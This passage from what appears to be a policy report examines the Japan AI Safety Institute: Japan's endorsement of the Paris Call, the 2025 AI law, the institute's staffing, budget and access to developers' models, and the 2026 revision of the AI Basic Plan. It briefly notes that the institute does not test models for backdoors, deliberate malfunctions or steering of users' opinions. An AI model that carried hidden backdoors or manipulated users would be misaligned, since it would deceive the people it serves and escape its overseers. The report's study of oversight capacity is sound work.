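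The Dutch list is preferable for two reasons. First, the Canadian page carried a notice that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that an update was under way, so three late additions would explain the difference. Second, the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas that need urgent results. The Dutch text has the word in the same place but the Canadian text does not, which suggests that Canada posted an earlier draft.

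The Dutch list has a weakness too, because it omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that appears on the Canadian list. Some press reports also conflict with it. The Next Web still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, and a day later a photo caption in Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) stated that Takaichi had not signed. Both could have relied on the shorter list. Japan therefore probably endorsed the Paris Call, but confirmation from Tokyo would be much better evidence than a Dutch web page. Jiji's report mentions neither a signature nor a refusal, and Takaichi's reported remarks include no objection to the text.

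Whether Japan signed matters because parts of the Paris Call are firmer than the Seoul texts, which left the exchange of evaluations optional. The signatories in Paris agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold red teaming protocols and test results. They also mentioned the Network as a way to make results easier to compare. If Japan did sign, outsiders can check whether J-AISI publishes its findings in that format.

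### A summit in Japan

Japan also wants to host one of these summits. On 19 December 2025, a digital policy panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to consider it. The same day, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, Takaichi instructed the ministries to work towards holding an AI summit in Japan as early as possible. The panel saw the summit as part of a larger plan in which J-AISI would help build a safety and security network that included developing countries.

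Macron welcomed the plan when he met Takaichi on 1 April 2026, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The two leaders also called for deeper cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models. Japan raised the idea of an early summit again in parliamentary vice-minister Onishi's statement at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the statement as *ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ 大西政務官ステートメント（仮訳）*.

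At the French meeting in November, almost eleven months after she instructed the ministries, Takaichi still described the summit as an aim. She said Japan hoped to use it to advance international cooperation, and linked it to the government's wider diplomacy for a "free and open Indo-Pacific". Jiji's account of her remarks gives no date or host city for the summit.

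## The Japan AI Safety Institute's powers and resources under the 2025 AI law

Two of the Seoul pledges, to expand Japan's safety institute (J-AISI) and to promote external evaluation of potentially dangerous frontier models, depend mainly on what Japan does at home. J-AISI had been working for over a year when parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act came fully into force on 1 September, and the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under it on 23 December. The plan gave J-AISI a bigger role, but neither the plan nor the Act gave it any power over companies.

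### A duty to cooperate, but no penalties

Most of the 28 articles in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) concern research, education, shared facilities and the organisation of government. These are the most relevant to safety:

- **Article 13** tells the government to establish guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. It did so in December 2025.
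- **Article 16** tells the government to follow AI trends and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate uses of AI infringe people's rights. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures".
- **Article 18** tells the government to draw up the AI Basic Plan. A headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, with the prime minister in the chair, prepares the draft. The cabinet then has to approve it, and any later changes.

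Article 7 applies to businesses that develop AI products, provide AI services or use AI in their work. They "must cooperate" with the government's measures, whereas ordinary citizens only have to "endeavor" to do so. But the Act contains no penalty for a company that refuses, and it does not let officials search offices, demand access to a model or order a product off the market. The phrase "other necessary measures" is open-ended, but it would be a weak basis for compulsion because the Act attaches no procedure or sanction to it. The Act also has no clause on companies based abroad, which develop most of the models that worried the ministers in Seoul.

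Companies still have reasons to cooperate. Existing laws on data protection, intellectual property and consumer protection continue to apply to AI, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Post Election Japan* (2026). The firm thinks companies in Japan are more at risk of losing customers' trust than of being fined. The government has to review the Act in light of international trends and other changes, so it could propose penalties later.

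### How J-AISI's tests should feed into investigations

The Act does not mention J-AISI. J-AISI's role is based on cabinet policy, starting with a 2024 innovation strategy that made it Japan's central institution for AI safety. In passages of the first AI Basic Plan that the Cabinet Office quoted in March 2026, the cabinet promised to strengthen J-AISI so that it could assess AI models properly, and to double its staff immediately. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), published by the Cabinet Office, also tasks several ministries with developing testbeds for measuring AI's performance and trustworthiness.

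This arrangement lets the government expand J-AISI without waiting for parliament, but a later cabinet could also shrink it without parliament. It also gives J-AISI no legal authority of its own over companies. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures, so the duty would presumably cover a request from J-AISI only if the request were part of such a measure.

The Cabinet Office describes an intended cycle in which J-AISI assesses AI models against the Article 13 guidelines and the older AI Guidelines for Business. The government then uses the results in its Article 16 investigations and revises the guidelines if the findings show a need. Under the Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan, J-AISI would give technical support on deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, and false information or bias that leads to discrimination in education or hiring.

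Suppose a program for ranking job applicants seems to mark women down. J-AISI could test it with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The government could compare the results with complaints and the maker's explanation, and advise the maker to correct the fault. If other products had the same problem, the government could also change the guidelines. But neither J-AISI nor the government could use the Act to force the maker to provide the program for testing.

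The process suits harms of this kind better than the severe risks named in Seoul. Article 16 investigations of rights infringements start from cases, but a government would want to know before any case arose that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The article also allows more general research, so J-AISI could study such a model if it had access and capable staff.

### An institute spread across the government

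J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization". Besides the twelve ministries and agencies, it has five partner organisations: IPA, the National Institute of Informatics, the research institute RIKEN, and the national institutes for communications technology (NICT) and industrial technology (AIST). A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy. A steering committee under J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, reviews the projects.

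IPA, which hosts the secretariat, answers to METI and the Digital Agency. The Cabinet Office therefore leads on policy but does not supervise IPA, which runs J-AISI. For the projects in its January 2026 work plan, METI shows funds passing from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA, and then to private contractors.

Some staff also work at IPA or RIKEN, and Murakami is also group chief data officer at Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, including one for guides and one for standards. A chart in the institute's July slides shows only three, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. This may reflect a move from writing guides towards testing, but the chart does not show how many people work in each team.

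The July slides also use a new English name for IPA, the Innovation Platform Agency, although one chart keeps a version of the old name.

### Staff and money

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (December 2025) put the staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) at roughly 30. The institute reported about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, and the Cabinet Office counted 31 in April. The number had hardly changed more than three months after the cabinet promised to double it "immediately". J-AISI's July slides give no headcount.

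The government has three different targets for J-AISI's size:

| Staff | Where the target comes from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | First AI Basic Plan, which promised to double the staff | "Immediately" in the plan; fiscal 2026 on the Cabinet Office's roadmap |
| 100 | Cabinet Office roadmap of April 2026 | Fiscal 2028 |
| 200 | Prime Minister Takaichi's instruction of 19 December 2025 | None |

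Even if the roadmap is fully met, J-AISI will have only half the staff by fiscal 2028 that Takaichi's target of 200 calls for. Takaichi chose that target to match Britain's institute, which aims to grow to 300.

To reach 60 staff, J-AISI has been recruiting researchers, and the Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend it people for one or two years. The provisional total was 13 loaned staff, with the first due in April 2026 and the rest by about July. If all of them came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people and still need 16 more. Five of the 13 posts are for work on industry guidelines, data quality and certification, and three are for administration. Only three are for AI security and national security, so the loaned staff will probably help J-AISI more with coordination than with testing frontier models.

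The budget has grown much faster than the staff. J-AISI received 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. In the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, the government set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times as much. Part of the 8.8 billion yen is for AIST research on robots that work alongside people. Another part is for the safety of frontier models, but the Cabinet Office describes this item as a study to prepare for a dedicated testbed, so it is not yet a testing programme.

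Supplementary budgets add money during the year but do not guarantee the same amount later, which makes it harder to offer long-term jobs. Regular budget requests have been much smaller. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office asked for 680 million yen for J-AISI and related organisations to help make AI agents secure, according to a government summary of the budget requests. It asked for another 500 million yen for surveys, including some on how AI infringes people's rights.

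### Comparison with Britain and the United States

Japanese official sources give these figures for the three institutes:

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff according to the Cabinet Office (April 2026) | 31 | Over 200, including 90 experts (as of September 2025) | About 30 (as of 2024) |
| Staff according to J-AISI (March 2026) | About 30 | About 200 | About 60 |
| Budget cited by the Cabinet Office | 380 million yen (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget) | £100 million at the start, or about 20 billion yen | $10 million in 2024, or about 1.5 billion yen |

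The two sources' figures for the American institute's staff differ by a factor of two. J-AISI's figure is probably closer to the institute's recent size, because the Cabinet Office used information from 2024 and the institute may well have grown since. The budget figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different kinds of funding, but Japan's 8.8 billion yen for fiscal 2025 is well above the American figure, which suggests that J-AISI's main shortage is now of people.

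But staff numbers cannot fully explain what J-AISI does not do. By the Cabinet Office's count, the American institute was no larger than J-AISI, yet it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Unlike J-AISI, it had the advantages of belonging to NIST, which specialises in measurement and standards, and of dealing with developers from its own country.

### Two accounts of J-AISI's limits

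The Cabinet Office's April 2026 assessment of J-AISI found that it could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and noted that institutes in other countries had dedicated testbeds and computing power. Japan's national research institutes had expertise in AI safety, but J-AISI could only use their results, not direct their work. J-AISI had also recently begun paying private companies to do some of its work.

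The Cabinet Office said J-AISI was not testing models for backdoors (hidden ways to trigger unwanted behaviour), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. It blamed a lack of staff and money, and concluded that J-AISI had therefore produced only guides for companies. In its January work plan, METI had similarly called the institute's staff and budget weak.

In its annual report, published a week before the Cabinet Office's plan, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) put more weight on its working conditions. AI specialists are scarce everywhere, and civil service pay rules make them harder to hire. J-AISI's member organisations have different rules for handling information, and its several layers of governance slow its decisions. More money alone would not solve these problems. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) panel that wanted a summit in Japan had already proposed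 letting J-AISI pay experts more than ordinary civil servants.

J-AISI released a free evaluation tool in September 2025, so the claim that it produced only guides is too strong. J-AISI writes that "we developed" the tool, while the Cabinet Office says that NEC and other contractors built it and J-AISI published it under its own name. Both statements can be true if J-AISI designed the project and paid others to write the software. Contracting out is normal, but it leaves the institute with less expertise for building the next tool.

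The Cabinet Office had an interest in judging J-AISI harshly because the same plan includes arguments for a larger J-AISI and a possible share for the Cabinet Office in supervising it. But J-AISI agrees on the central point. In its report, it lists in-house evaluation as something to develop and promises to "start building" an environment for testing AI made by others. The evidence is therefore strong that J-AISI could not evaluate frontier models by itself in spring 2026.

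The Cabinet Office proposes that companies and researchers help create the benchmarks, while J-AISI gains enough skill to run evaluations and advise ministries on rules. It does not want J-AISI simply to copy the British institute. J-AISI would also continue its work on guides, certification and international cooperation. During consultations, one participant urged J-AISI to set priorities that fit its resources and timetable. That seems right, because a staff of 30 or even 60 could easily spend all its time on work other than frontier models.

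### Agreements with developers and access to their models

On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi the same day. The Cabinet Office lists the main areas of cooperation:

- sharing information and good practice on evaluating models
- developing tools and benchmarks for measuring models' abilities and risks
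- exchanging views on trends and future technology

This list does not include access to models before release. The memorandum could make such access easier to arrange, but by itself it is weak evidence of external evaluation. J-AISI's report for the year to March 2026 mentions no other agreement with an AI developer.

In its December 2025 proposal, the LDP panel called for J-AISI to become an institution that developers around the world would ask to evaluate their frontier models before release. J-AISI would rely on other organisations for these evaluations at first and later do them itself. It would also seek agreements with the leading developers.

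The Cabinet Office's roadmap is broadly similar. J-AISI would first build a test environment and then evaluate how people could misuse frontier models, including new products from companies that had signed agreements with it. None of this had happened by April 2026, so J-AISI had not yet tested a frontier model before its release. No such test appears in J-AISI's July slides.

J-AISI will probably find it harder to get access to unreleased models than to get equipment. It cannot compel a foreign developer to share a model, and the developer's own government may have a say. Even Britain's early access to the newest American models was in doubt after reports that the White House had restricted it, until Britain's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that it would continue, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. J-AISI would be asking for similar treatment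 with much less experience to offer in return.

### Models developed in Japan

The Seoul pledge on external evaluation covers only domestically developed models, so Japan has had little to evaluate under it. Most high-performance models come from the United States and China, according to Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, in Japan Today. The Cabinet Office puts private investment in AI in 2024 at about $0.9 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States.

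Japan therefore cannot have clearly broken the pledge so far. The case would be harder if a Japanese company took a powerful foreign open-weight model and trained it further. The ministers did not explain whether that would count as developing the model in Japan, but there would be a good argument that it should if the extra training gave the model dangerous new abilities.

The government is also trying to strengthen domestic models. Since February 2024, the GENIAC programme has helped Japanese developers obtain computing power (鶴岡, 2025, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*). The fiscal 2026 budget includes 387.3 billion yen for a model that can handle several kinds of data and serve as a basis for robots, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. That is about 44 times the amount set aside to strengthen J-AISI in the previous year's supplementary budget.

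This model may never reach the frontier or pose a severe risk. But the government could promote external evaluation without new powers by making testing by J-AISI or another outside body a condition of public funding. That would also let J-AISI practise on a model whose developer had a strong reason to cooperate.

For now, most of the risk to people in Japan comes from foreign models, so the plans to evaluate those are more useful than anything the Seoul pledge requires.

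### The 2026 revision and the question of supervision

The government began revising the AI Basic Plan about six months after adopting it. It released a draft in June 2026 with the cyberattack risks of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet approved the final version on 14 July. The revised plan called for closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers to deal with the growing threat of cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026).

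In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government also aims to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". This aim is hard to reconcile with evaluating frontier models, because J-AISI needs foreign developers to provide them. Being able to test models independently would at least help Japan decide which ones to rely on.

The revised plan promises a stronger secretariat for the cabinet's AI headquarters, which the Cabinet Office runs. In December 2025, the LDP panel had proposed a more direct change, in which the Cabinet Office would jointly supervise J-AISI's work and both it and METI would provide stable funding. This could bring the people who set J-AISI's policy closer to those who control its staff and money. It could also add another layer to an institute that already has trouble making quick decisions, unless the government simplified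 the rest of the structure at the same time.

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office planned to consider the proposal by the end of spring and noted that joint supervision would require a change in the law. On 1 July, the Japan AI Safety Institute still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.
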